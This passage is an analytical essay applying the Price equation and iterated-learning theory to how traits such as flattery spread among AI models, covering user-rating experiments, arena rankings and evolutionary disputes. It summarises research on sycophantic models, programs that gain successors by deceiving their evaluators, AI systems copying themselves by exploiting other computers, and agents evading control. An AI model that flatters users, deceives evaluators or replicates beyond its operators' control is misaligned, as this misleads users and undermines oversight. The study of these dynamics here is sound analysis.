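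Researchers still disagree about causes. Scott-Phillips and colleagues deny that culture has one set of mechanisms for copying and a separate set of factors that determine what succeeds. Memory, for instance, may affect both which version of a tale a narrator chooses to retell and how the narrator reconstructs it. When the two terms share a cause, as they may with user ratings of AI models, researchers can still measure them, but a reform aimed at that cause may change both. In the example of the verbal habit, halving m would bring the habit down to 10%, and halving s would let it rise to 40%. A reform that halved both would leave it at 20% and would appear to have had no effect, so experiments need to vary the two forces separately.

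## What counts as reproduction among AI models

The Price equation requires a list of parents and their descendants. Biologists can usually tell which organism is whose offspring, but with AI, several things could count as the parent. The choice changes which descendants are counted and sometimes reverses the conclusion about selection. An observer therefore has to choose a unit before counting descendants, tracing lineages or measuring a starting frequency.

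### Five candidate units

| Unit | What a descendant is | Who decides whether to make one |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | The same answer, when the model gives it after a training step | The developer, through the reward and the training method |
| Training checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training) | A later checkpoint that continues from it | The engineers running the training |
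| Released model | A later model that receives its weights, outputs or instructions | The developer, or anyone at all if the weights are public |
| Prompt or persona | A copied or rewritten prompt, or a later conversation in which the same character appears | Users, developers, or software that rewrites prompts |
| Design practice, such as a training recipe | Another team's use of the practice | The researchers and managers who adopt it |

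Most training runs produce a single line of checkpoints. Each checkpoint has one descendant, so the selection term is zero, as it is in a chain of retellings. Selection can occur when engineers split a run into several branches and continue only some of them.

Released models are the natural unit for studying how a trait spreads, but they can have more than one parent. If a developer fine-tunes one company's open model on answers from another company's model, the result descends from both. Crediting each parent with a full descendant would count the new model twice, so the observer has to divide the credit, and how to divide it is partly a matter of convention. Running a model on more computers adds no descendants if a descendant must be a later model. But someone measuring how much flattery people encounter might reasonably weight each model by its number of users.

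Whether anything reproduces can depend on whether the unit is the prompt or the model. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of twenty AI agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Every agent ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only their system prompts differed. In the two market conditions, agents that ran out of money dropped out, and each replacement received a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The prompts therefore formed a population with parents, descendants and differences in fitness, although the model stayed the same throughout.

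In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) describes another kind of reproduction, in which algorithms pass from parents' devices to their children's. An algorithm's fitness would then depend partly on how many children its owners had.

Design practices matter because a practice can spread by selection while the trait it produces spreads by attraction. Suppose one company starts to train on users' thumbs-up ratings, its product does well, and ten competitors adopt the method. The practice has spread by selection, since developers copied it in preference to others. If it makes each competitor's next model flatter users more, flattery has spread among the models by attraction, because the more flattering models descend from blunter ones. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, approvingly quotes Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning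 acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems face no pressure to survive. If Drexler is right, a study of model family trees could miss much of the selection.

### One training run at two levels

Suppose a model flatters in 10% of its answers, and reinforcement learning raises this to 15%.

Take the answers as the population first. The trait value z is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. An answer's fitness w is its probability after training divided by its probability before, the definition that Soubki and colleagues used. If all flattering answers gain in the same proportion, each has a fitness of 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. The others have a fitness of 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. Average fitness is 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after. The covariance is therefore:

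Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄ = (0.10 × 1.5) − (1 × 0.10) = 0.05

The selection term is 0.05, which is the whole change, so the transformation term is zero.

Now take model versions as the population. There is one parent, with a trait value of 0.10, and it has one child, with a trait value of 0.15. With a single parent, fitness can't vary, so the covariance is zero:

Cov(w, z) = (1 × 0.10) − (1 × 0.10) = 0

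E(w Δz)/w̄ = 1 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.05

The whole change is now transformation.

Both descriptions are correct because they explain different things. The first explains how the model changed: training made some of its possible answers more likely at the expense of others. The second shows that the change did not come from flattering models having more successors than blunt ones. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses "Darwinian" for selection among existing models or agents and "Lamarckian" for learned improvements that later ones inherit, so it would classify this run as Lamarckian.

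With several models, the two levels combine. Suppose model A flatters in 10% of its answers and model B in 20%. A has one descendant, B has three, and training raises each descendant's rate five percentage points above its parent's. The average across models rises from 15% to 22.5%. If we count models, selection contributes 2.5 points and transformation 5. An observer who pooled the answers of all the models in each generation would attribute the full 7.5 points to selection. That figure would be arithmetically correct, but it would combine the effect of developers building more on B with the effect of a training reward that favoured flattery.

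The two causes need different remedies, so a report that selection raised flattery by some amount is hard to use unless it also specifies which population selection acted on. Researchers can also easily switch from one population to another without noticing, for instance by showing that training selects flattering answers and concluding that flattering models are driving out blunt ones.

### Who controls reproduction

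Researchers also disagree about whether AI models undergo Darwinian evolution, and much of the disagreement concerns what determines fitness. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition determines it. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. In the paper's fictional illustration, companies give their AI agents side-constraints such as "don't break the law", and less responsible companies weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the weaker constraint have more options and generally do better, so they spread as companies with less capable designs copy them. People still choose which agents to use, but those who don't choose the more capable ones lose to their rivals.

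Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks relies on a very undemanding definition of natural selection. Dog breeding has variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

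They also point out that engineers plan their changes, often make large ones, and borrow ideas from other companies, which makes AI less like textbook Darwinian evolution. In the Price equation, planned changes from parent to descendant go into the transformation term, so if they are right, attraction should be strong among AI models. Borrowing is harder to place because it mixes the lines of descent between models. It is easier to track if the unit is the design practice, since that is what companies borrow from each other.

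Boudry and Friederich dispute the view that competition erodes safety by citing aviation, where airlines competed and flying became much safer. Passengers wanted safety, and an airline with a bad record could lose its business. The comparison is less reassuring about flattery, because a plane crash is obvious to everyone, whereas the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering answers as better.

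*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment without that control. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, one of the paper's examples of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

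Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and single out the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry objects that an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores on coding tests that people chose. Boudry seems right about this case, given the definition of a breeder scenario.

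The two sides also disagree about whether breeders can keep control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect human control over their reproduction, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might affect it. It adds that imperfect control favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But skill at chess doesn't help a program copy itself or mislead its operators, the way skill at writing software could.

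Open models, which anyone can copy and modify, are harder to classify. Müller and colleagues see the many users, hobbyists and competitors who choose among them as closer to an ecology than to husbandry. Boudry calls these people a large number of breeders, like the thousands of farmers who produced medieval crop varieties. Both accept that a platform might select for engagement and so favour traits its users would be better off without. Boudry compares this to the tobacco industry, where people deliberately made a product more addictive.

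Boudry condensed these arguments in a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks the claim that we are close to it is overstated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding by humans can go wrong too, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders also worked from visible traits, without knowing any genetics.

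Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. Selection would also require the copies to differ in inherited ways that affected how many further copies they made.

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues was a breeder scenario, since the researchers wrote the market rules, but it shows that controlling reproduction doesn't give control over every trait. In one condition, agents paid for each token (a short piece of text) they produced, and wrong answers cost nothing. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over the 25 rounds, although no rule rewarded mistakes. Prompts that discouraged written working saved money, but without the working the model got more sums wrong. Rewriting the prompts doesn't explain the fall, because accuracy rose from 38% to 67% when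 the researchers replaced agents at random, though with only ten runs that rise could have been chance.

The Price equation works the same way no matter who controls reproduction. If flattering models leave more descendants, the covariance is positive whether a manager chose them or they copied themselves. The dispute over control therefore can't settle how flattery spread, but it does affect where to look for evidence. Under breeding, there may be records of why someone chose one model over another, as there are for the GPT-4o update. In an ecosystem, researchers could only count the copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agent systems keep lineage records of prompts, memories, merged models, reward models and other components. These records are meant for regulation, but they would also give researchers many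 of the links between parents and descendants that they now lack.

### Programs that design their successors

If AI systems come to design later ones, control could be divided. In Harris (2026), *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, each program designs its possible successors, and humans decide how much computing power to give them. The fitness of program m, written f_m, is in effect the number of descendants that humans allow it. Q_nm is the probability that a descendant of m is program n. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the amount of program n in the next generation is:

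y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

The sum runs over all possible parents. Humans set f, and the programs' code determines Q. In Price equation terms, humans decide how many descendants each parent has, and the programs determine how those descendants differ from it.

Setting f doesn't guarantee that fitness will rise. Suppose each program designs only one kind of successor, so that every generation contains a single kind of program. The covariance is then zero, as it was for the single training run, and fitness can fall in every generation, even towards zero. Humans could withhold computing power, but there would be no better program to give it to.

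Immediate fitness can also be a poor predictor of long-run success. A program with a fitness of 3 whose successors all have a fitness of 1 has three descendants in every later generation. If a program and all its successors have a fitness of 2, it has four descendants in the second generation and eight in the third. Harris therefore measures success by the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which a program's descendants multiply in each generation.

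Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the program that produced it and makes only copies of itself. Locked copies preserve each good design even if its other successors are worse, and the fittest locked copies eventually outgrow everything else.

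The fittest programs may not be the most useful. Suppose one program gets three descendants through its ability, while another gets two through ability and two more by deceiving its evaluators. If both only copy themselves, the ratio of deceptive programs to their rivals grows by a factor of 4/3 each generation. Starting from equal numbers, the deceptive programs make up about 95% of the population after ten generations. Harris's own result covers programs whose ability and deception vary independently and add together to give fitness. Under the same two conditions as before, ability and deception both rise to their highest reachable values.

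Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would no longer gain descendants by deceiving evaluators. The model leaves out communication between programs and the merging or partial reuse of earlier systems, so it only loosely matches how AI is developed today.

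## Whether models with the trait leave more descendants

Once an observer has decided what counts as a descendant, the most direct test for selection is to measure the trait in a set of parent models, count each one's descendants, and check whether the two are correlated. The covariance term in the Price equation measures this association. The observer then has to find out whether the trait caused the association, because models with the trait may be popular for some other reason.

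A test usually has fewer independent cases than models. If a thousand fine-tuned models inherited their flattery from ten base models, the number of independent cases is closer to ten than a thousand. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares human ratings of ten models, a correlation across that many models has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance.

### Substitutes for a count of descendants

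For open models, the natural measure is the number of derivative models that other people build. On Hugging Face, uploaders name the parent in a tag, so the count misses models uploaded without one. It also mixes different kinds of derivative, such as fine-tuned models and quantizations, which are compressed versions of the same model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes an IBM model with 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tuned models and 13 were quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, so counting all 18 equally would give most of the weight to models that had no descendants.

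Downloads are easier to count than descendants, but they don't measure how often people build on a model. The most downloaded model on the site was a detector of explicit images, while the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. A company that runs a detector on many servers may download it thousands of times without building a new model from it.

Companies keep the weights of closed models private, so outsiders can rarely see which models descend from them. Share of users is an imperfect substitute for counting descendants, because it depends heavily on which model an app offers by default and affects the number of descendants only if developers build their next model from the one people use most.

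Models also gain descendants when their outputs become training data. Developers seldom disclose whose outputs they used, and text on the web rarely names the model that wrote it. A count of descendants therefore probably misses the most for the models that people use most.

Time in service is another possible measure, since developers have more chances to build on a model that stays available. But a company may retire a model early because its successor is ready, and in that case a short time in service is a sign that the lineage is doing well.

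Age distorts most of these measures, because older models have had longer to gain descendants. This is a serious problem if the trait has changed over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for how much they behaved like a friend, for example by joking or claiming to have feelings. The average rose by 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. Colder models therefore tend to be older, and a simple count of descendants would make coldness look like an advantage. Counting only descendants that appear within a year of the parent's release would largely solve this if the dates are right, but Hugging Face dates every model uploaded before 2 March 2022 to that day.

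### Hitchhiking on capability

Developers prefer to build on capable models, and this can create a strong association between flattery and success even if nobody cares about flattery. Consider 20 invented models:

| | Flattering models | Blunt models |
|---|---|---|
| More capable | 8, with 5 descendants each | 2, with 5 descendants each |
| Less capable | 2, with 1 descendant each | 8, with 1 descendant each |
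| Average number of descendants | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Half of the parents flatter, but 42 of the 60 descendants come from flattering parents. If every descendant inherits its parent's trait, the share of flatterers rises from 50% to 70%. Within each row, though, flattering and blunt models average the same number of descendants, so flattery is not associated with leaving more descendants once we hold capability fixed.

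The raw comparison can even make a trait look helpful when it reduces a model's descendants. Suppose flattery reduced every flatterer's descendants by a fifth. The capable flatterers would leave 4 each and the other flatterers 0.8, an average of 3.36. Flatterers would still average more descendants than non-flatterers, and flattery would still spread.

Soubki and colleagues produced this effect, called hitchhiking, among the answers of a single model. The term comes from genetics, where a neutral or mildly harmful variant can become common because it lies close to a useful one on the DNA. Hitchhiking should be at least as easy among whole models, since a fine-tuned copy starts with all its parent's habits.

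The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction with a toy that sorts balls through sieves with smaller and smaller holes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because size determines which balls pass through. Likewise, the table shows selection of flattering models but selection for capability. A developer could train the flattery out of a capable model without reducing its number of descendants.

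Price, speed and reputation can mislead in the same way. For instance, a famous company's models may flatter users more because the company has more user ratings to train on. Comparing models from one developer, released at about the same time and price, reduces this problem but leaves very few models to compare.

An observer can also control for too much. If they measure capability by users' votes, and users vote for flattery, then holding that measure fixed removes part of the effect they are looking for.

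### Length and formatting in chatbot rankings

Public rankings of chatbots provide much more data than family trees do. In an arena, a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer, so the models' names can't sway the vote directly. The votes show which traits might make people adopt a model, though they don't measure how many descendants it leaves.

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a method called style control. It assumes that the odds of model A beating model B follow this equation:

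log(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γΔ

Each β is a model's general strength, Δ is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, and γ is that feature's weight in the vote. Estimating them together holds each model's general strength fixed, much as the rows of the table hold capability fixed. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most. When they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

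Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the same approach to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena. When they did not control for which model wrote each answer, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning. Controlling for the model reduced this figure to 11%. Much of the raw association therefore came from differences between models, as in the invented example, but some of it remained.

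The corresponding figures were 8% for length and 17% for varied vocabulary. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, dropped 48 places, and GPT-5.3 climbed 43.

The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate than the raw one. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure built from benchmarks, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could easily be due to chance, so adjusting for formatting brought no clear improvement. Clear formatting may be part of a good answer, in which case style control also removes some of the quality. Zilinskas and colleagues say that settling this would take an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. Li and colleagues also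 called for randomised trials.

The weights differ between arenas too. In *RSI Arena*, with only 795 votes, lists carried the most weight, followed by bold text and then length. In Compar:IA, lists had almost no separate effect. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so it is hard to separate the effects of the three. Even within Compar:IA, the figure for bold text was 16% when users voted after one question and 3% when they voted after several. Users chose whether to continue, so we can't conclude that those who did had learned to ignore the formatting.

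Tone is closer to flattery than bold text is. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the method, reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

New confounders continue to turn up. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserted into ongoing conversations. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the earlier answers, and that the ranking now corrects for this. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time, since people may prefer the faster model.

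### Experiments that vary the trait

A stronger test would change only the trait. Researchers could train flattering and blunt versions of one base model, otherwise matched, offer them to developers at random, and count the models developers build from each. The experiments below measure only whether users like a model and want to use it again, not whether developers build on it.

It is difficult to change one trait without changing others. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated pairs of answers in which one was meant to be better, and that answer was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. They then had new versions written with the lengths reversed and asked the same judges to choose again. This still could not separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, because a shorter answer has less room for substance.

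Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to flattering answers. The published version of their study, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026, adds a third experiment and brings the number of participants to 2,405. People rated flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments where the paper gives a percentage, their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher. In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants that the answer came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Flattery increased the wish to return in that experiment too.

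Participants in these experiments didn't have to come back, however, so we know only what they said they would do. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so part of the effect might come from a dislike of criticism.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

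Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite preference at higher levels of flattery. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and donations, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was inclined to do. For a second version, instructed to flatter more, the gap was 59 points. Participants found the second version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again in a choice with real stakes, though the evidence for this last difference is weak (p < 0.10).

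These results fit together if people like some flattery but not too much. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern for friendliness, a related trait. They adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, from very cold to very warm, and 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. Moderately warm versions were the most appealing. Participants initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. A company that chose between versions after a day of testing would therefore favour warmth more strongly than one that waited a month.

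The basic test, the covariance between a trait and the number of descendants, can miss selection for intermediate values of the trait. Suppose three models flatter in 20%, 40% and 60% of their answers and leave 1, 3 and 1 descendants, respectively. The covariance is zero, although the middle model has three times as many descendants as either of the others. An observer has to plot descendants against the trait to see this pattern.

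Flattery may already be in roughly this position. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. They found that the average model was about as flattering as their ordinary chatbot, and that flattery had not risen over time. Either selection for a moderate level or training that pulls every new model towards the same level could hold the average there.

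### Two comparisons from genetics

Another test, from genetics, compares places where the trait matters a lot with places where it hardly matters. DNA can specify most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by any of several three-letter codons, and organisms use some of these synonyms more than others. Mutation may produce certain letters more often, which would affect genes whether or not the cell uses them much. Alternatively, the cell may translate some codons faster or more accurately, which would matter most in the genes it uses heavily. In the bacterium *E. coli* and in yeast, the heavily used genes show the strongest preference for the efficient codons. This is good evidence of selection, because a uniform mutation bias would not produce the difference.

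Flattery should likewise matter more to the success of a companion app than to that of a model that sorts invoices. Suppose, on the same test questions, flattery rose by 12 percentage points among companion models and by 4 among invoice sorters. The 4 points would be a rough estimate of what training adds everywhere, and selection might explain the other 8.

But a copying bias can also be stronger in some places than in others. When chromosomes exchange segments, the cell repairs mismatched DNA letters, and the repair tends to keep G and C over A and T. This process, called biased gene conversion, can spread a letter that doesn't help the organism. It is strongest where exchanges are most frequent, so it can produce a burst of change in one small region that looks just like adaptation.

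In 2006, biologists described a short stretch of DNA called HAR1 that had barely changed between chickens and chimpanzees but had acquired 18 changes in humans. Such rapid change suggested selection, but all 18 changes replaced an A or T with a G or C, and Nicolas Galtier and Laurent Duret argued the following year that biased gene conversion could explain regions of this kind.

The companies behind companion apps may well train harder on user ratings than the makers of invoice software. Attraction would then be strongest in the same models as selection, and the 8 points could come from either. Geneticists deal with this problem by checking whether the changes follow the importance of the gene or the local rate of genetic exchange. For AI, the most useful evidence comes from cases where one pressure is much stronger than the other. For example, if an employer chooses an assistant for its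 staff and the developer trains it on the staff's ratings, users' tastes affect the training much more than the choice of model.

### Violin sound holes

The size of each change can also be informative. In *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015) measured 470 violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops. Over two centuries, the f-shaped sound holes grew about 30% longer. The researchers estimate that this made the violin's lowest resonance about 60% more powerful. The makers might have planned the longer holes, or they might have made small accidental errors and then copied the instruments that sounded best.

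Nia and colleagues calculated how fast the second process could go. If a maker always copies the best violin in a small group, the average can move in each generation by the expected gap between the best and the average. For example, if errors in hole length have a standard deviation of 1 mm, the longest hole among four violins will exceed the average by about 1 mm. The actual change was slow enough to be consistent with this process. Two radical designs from the nineteenth century differed too much from earlier violins to be copying errors, and they had a weaker resonance.

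Mesoudi treats the study as evidence of small, undirected changes followed by selective copying. The unintuitive acoustics support this reading, since a maker could hardly have guessed that a longer, thinner hole would work better. But Nia and colleagues assumed selective copying on the basis of historical sources rather than observing it. Their calculation rules out large planned jumps more convincingly than a slight, steady bias. A rise of 30% in 200 years is only about 0.13% a year, and makers who habitually cut each hole slightly longer than the last could have produced it without preferring any violin to another.

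Researchers can measure such a bias directly in AI models because they can repeat the copying. If they fine-tune the same parent twenty times with different random settings, the scatter in the results shows the size of the accidental errors, and the average shift from the parent shows the bias.

### How much of a rise selection can explain

Selection favors flattery only if flattery itself causes models to leave more descendants. If careful experiments found no such effect, flattery might still spread by hitchhiking, attraction or chance. The experiments with users make some advantage plausible, at least for moderate flattery, but they don't show that selection produced most of the spread.

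Suppose, generously, that the 13% increase in people's stated likelihood of returning gave flattering models 13% more descendants. If 20% of models flatter at the start, selection alone would raise the share to 22% after one generation and about 27% after three. Reaching half would take eleven or twelve generations. If flattery actually spread from 20% to 50% of models in three generations, selection would account for less than a quarter of the rise.

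## Whether the outcome depends on how common the trait was at the start

Selection can only spread a trait that some model already has, whereas attraction can also create the trait when no model has it. An observer could therefore compare outcomes in populations where the trait starts out absent, rare or common.

### How long each process takes

Suppose models with a certain habit leave 10% more descendants than other models, and every descendant takes after its parent. If p is the share of models with the habit, the odds of the habit are p/(1 − p). Each generation multiplies the odds by 1.1:

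odds after t generations = 1.1^t × odds at the start

Suppose the odds of having the trait grow by 10% each generation. To go from a 1% share to 99%, the odds have to grow 9,801-fold, from 1:99 to 99:1, which takes about 96 generations (ln 9,801/ln 1.1). To go from 50% to 99%, they only have to grow 99-fold, which takes about 48 generations. If no model has the trait at the start, the odds stay at zero.

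Now suppose every model leaves one descendant, no copy loses the habit, and each copy that would otherwise lack it acquires it with probability 0.1. The share of models without the habit then shrinks by a tenth in each generation:

share without the habit after t generations = 0.9^t × share without it at the start

The share of models without the habit takes about 44 generations to fall to 1% if no model had the habit at the start, and about 37 if half of them did.

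| Share with the habit at the start | Generations to reach 99% by selection | Generations to reach 99% by attraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 44 |
| 0.01% | 145 | 44 |
| 1% | 96 | 44 |
| 50% | 48 | 37 |

For each tenfold reduction in the starting odds, selection needs about 24 more generations to spread the habit, while attraction needs almost no extra time. But if any models have the habit at the start, both processes end with nearly every model having it. Similar outcomes across several populations are therefore evidence of attraction only if some of those populations started without the habit, or with so little of it that selection hadn't had time to spread it.

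Few model families have existed for close to 44 generations, but the difference is visible after one. When the habit starts at 1%, selection adds about 0.1 percentage points in the next generation and attraction adds 9.9. When it starts at 50%, selection adds 2.4 points and attraction adds 5. A low starting share therefore slows selection but speeds up attraction.

The history of AI has happened only once, from one starting point, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from experiments in which researchers choose the starting point.

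### The cost of starting rare

Lo and Zhao prove a version of this contrast in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a draft dated November 2026. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, A and B. Only one action leads to offspring in any generation, and it is the same one for everyone, so a lineage whose members all choose A dies out the first time B succeeds. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one whose members choose each action as often as it succeeds. If A succeeds 80% of the time, 80% of them choose A.

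If A pays off with probability p and a share f of the population chooses it, the growth that the population loses by not matching the odds is:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Suppose p has been 0.5 for a long time and then changes permanently to 0.8. A small fraction of the population, q₀, already chooses A 80% of the time, while everyone else still chooses it 50% of the time. Under Darwinian evolution, nobody's behaviour changes, so the population can adapt only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other. Its growth advantage per generation, Δ, equals the growth the old behaviour loses, about 0.19 here.

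Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives the expected time until the loss falls to a chosen fraction of its initial value. When the well-adapted lineage is rare, this time grows in proportion to ln(1/q₀)/Δ. In the example, each tenfold reduction in q₀ adds about 12 generations. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. It grows without limit as q₀ approaches zero, and if q₀ is zero the population never adapts.

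Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fixed fraction, λ, of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and passes on the result. The second theorem shows that the expected adaptation time then has an upper limit that holds for every q₀, including zero. If λ is 0.1 and nobody starts with the best behaviour, the loss falls to 1% of its initial value in 24 generations.

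Both theorems assume large lineages, no mutation, and an environment that changes once and then keeps the same odds. The second also assumes that learning always moves towards the best behaviour at a constant rate. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, because learning that works in the same way from any starting point will remove the starting point's effect.

AI training moves a model towards whatever its evaluators reward, which may not be the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao consider this problem in agents that also generate and test variants of themselves. If the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, the agents converge on it, and testing more variants only gets them there faster. Selection based on real outcomes can correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

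### Learners who converge on their own biases

The theory of iterated learning offers an explanation for the direction of learning. It describes a chain in which each learner studies examples produced by the previous learner and then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible language a probability before the learner hears any examples. The learner then uses the examples to update these probabilities, and the updated set is called the posterior.

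Some learners may choose a language by sampling from the posterior, so they adopt a language with a posterior probability of 70% about 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner speaks a given language then approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. The prior influences every step, so it eventually outweighs the first learner's language, which enters the chain only once.

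The core of the proof is short. Suppose a teacher speaks language h with its prior probability, P(h). The probability that a learner hears examples d is then P(d), the average of P(d|h) over the prior. The learner adopts language h′ with probability P(h′|d), so the overall probability of h′ is:

Σ P(h′|d)P(d) = Σ P(d|h′)P(h′) = P(h′)

The sums run over all possible examples. The middle step uses Bayes' rule, and the last step holds because the probabilities of the examples add up to 1. Once the chain matches the prior, another round of learning leaves it unchanged.

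Griffiths and Kalish give an example with two languages that apply a word to different sets of objects. Suppose the languages agree about half of the objects, each learner hears about one object, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language a probability of 60%. If each learner samples a language from the posterior, the probability that a learner speaks the first language settles at 60%. The influence of the starting language shrinks by about 60% at every step, so about 1% remains after five learners.

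The result changes if every learner simply adopts the most probable language. Half the time the learner hears about an object on which the languages agree, and so learns nothing about which one the teacher speaks. A sampler would then adopt the first language 60% of the time, but a learner who picks the most probable language always adopts it. If s is the share of objects on which the languages agree and ε is the error rate, the long-run probability of the first language is:

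[s + (1 − s)ε]/[s + 2(1 − s)ε] = 0.525/0.55 ≈ 95%

The prior doesn't appear in this formula. Any prior probability between 50% and 95% gives the same result, so we can tell from the outcome which language the learners favour, but not how strongly. In the same way, a slight preference for agreeable answers among human raters could in principle make flattery very widespread.

Griffiths and Kalish extend the analysis to a large population in which everyone learns from a random member. The share of each language settles at the same value as in the chain if speakers of every language are equally likely to be learned from. Otherwise, the equation contains an extra factor for fitness, and the population may not match the prior.

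The learners must also have the same prior, and the chain must be able to move from any language to any other. If two languages never agree and speakers never make mistakes, no learner ever switches, so every learner speaks the first learner's language.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the prediction with people who learned how one quantity depended on another. The chains of learners tended towards a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first person in the chain saw.

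### Looking for a prior in language models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the theory to measure GPT-4's biases. They told the model a man's age and asked how long he would live, then picked a new age at random between 1 and the answer and asked again. If GPT-4 samples from a posterior, its answers should settle into its prior for lifespans. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps. In a task about cause and effect, chains with four different starting points had stabilized by the seventh or eighth step.

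In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in the next hundred. Its prediction set the bias of the coin for the next ten flips. Repeating this produced chains of predictions that moved towards almost all heads or almost all tails. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as reflecting GPT-4's prior, and noted that similar experiments with people had given a similar result.

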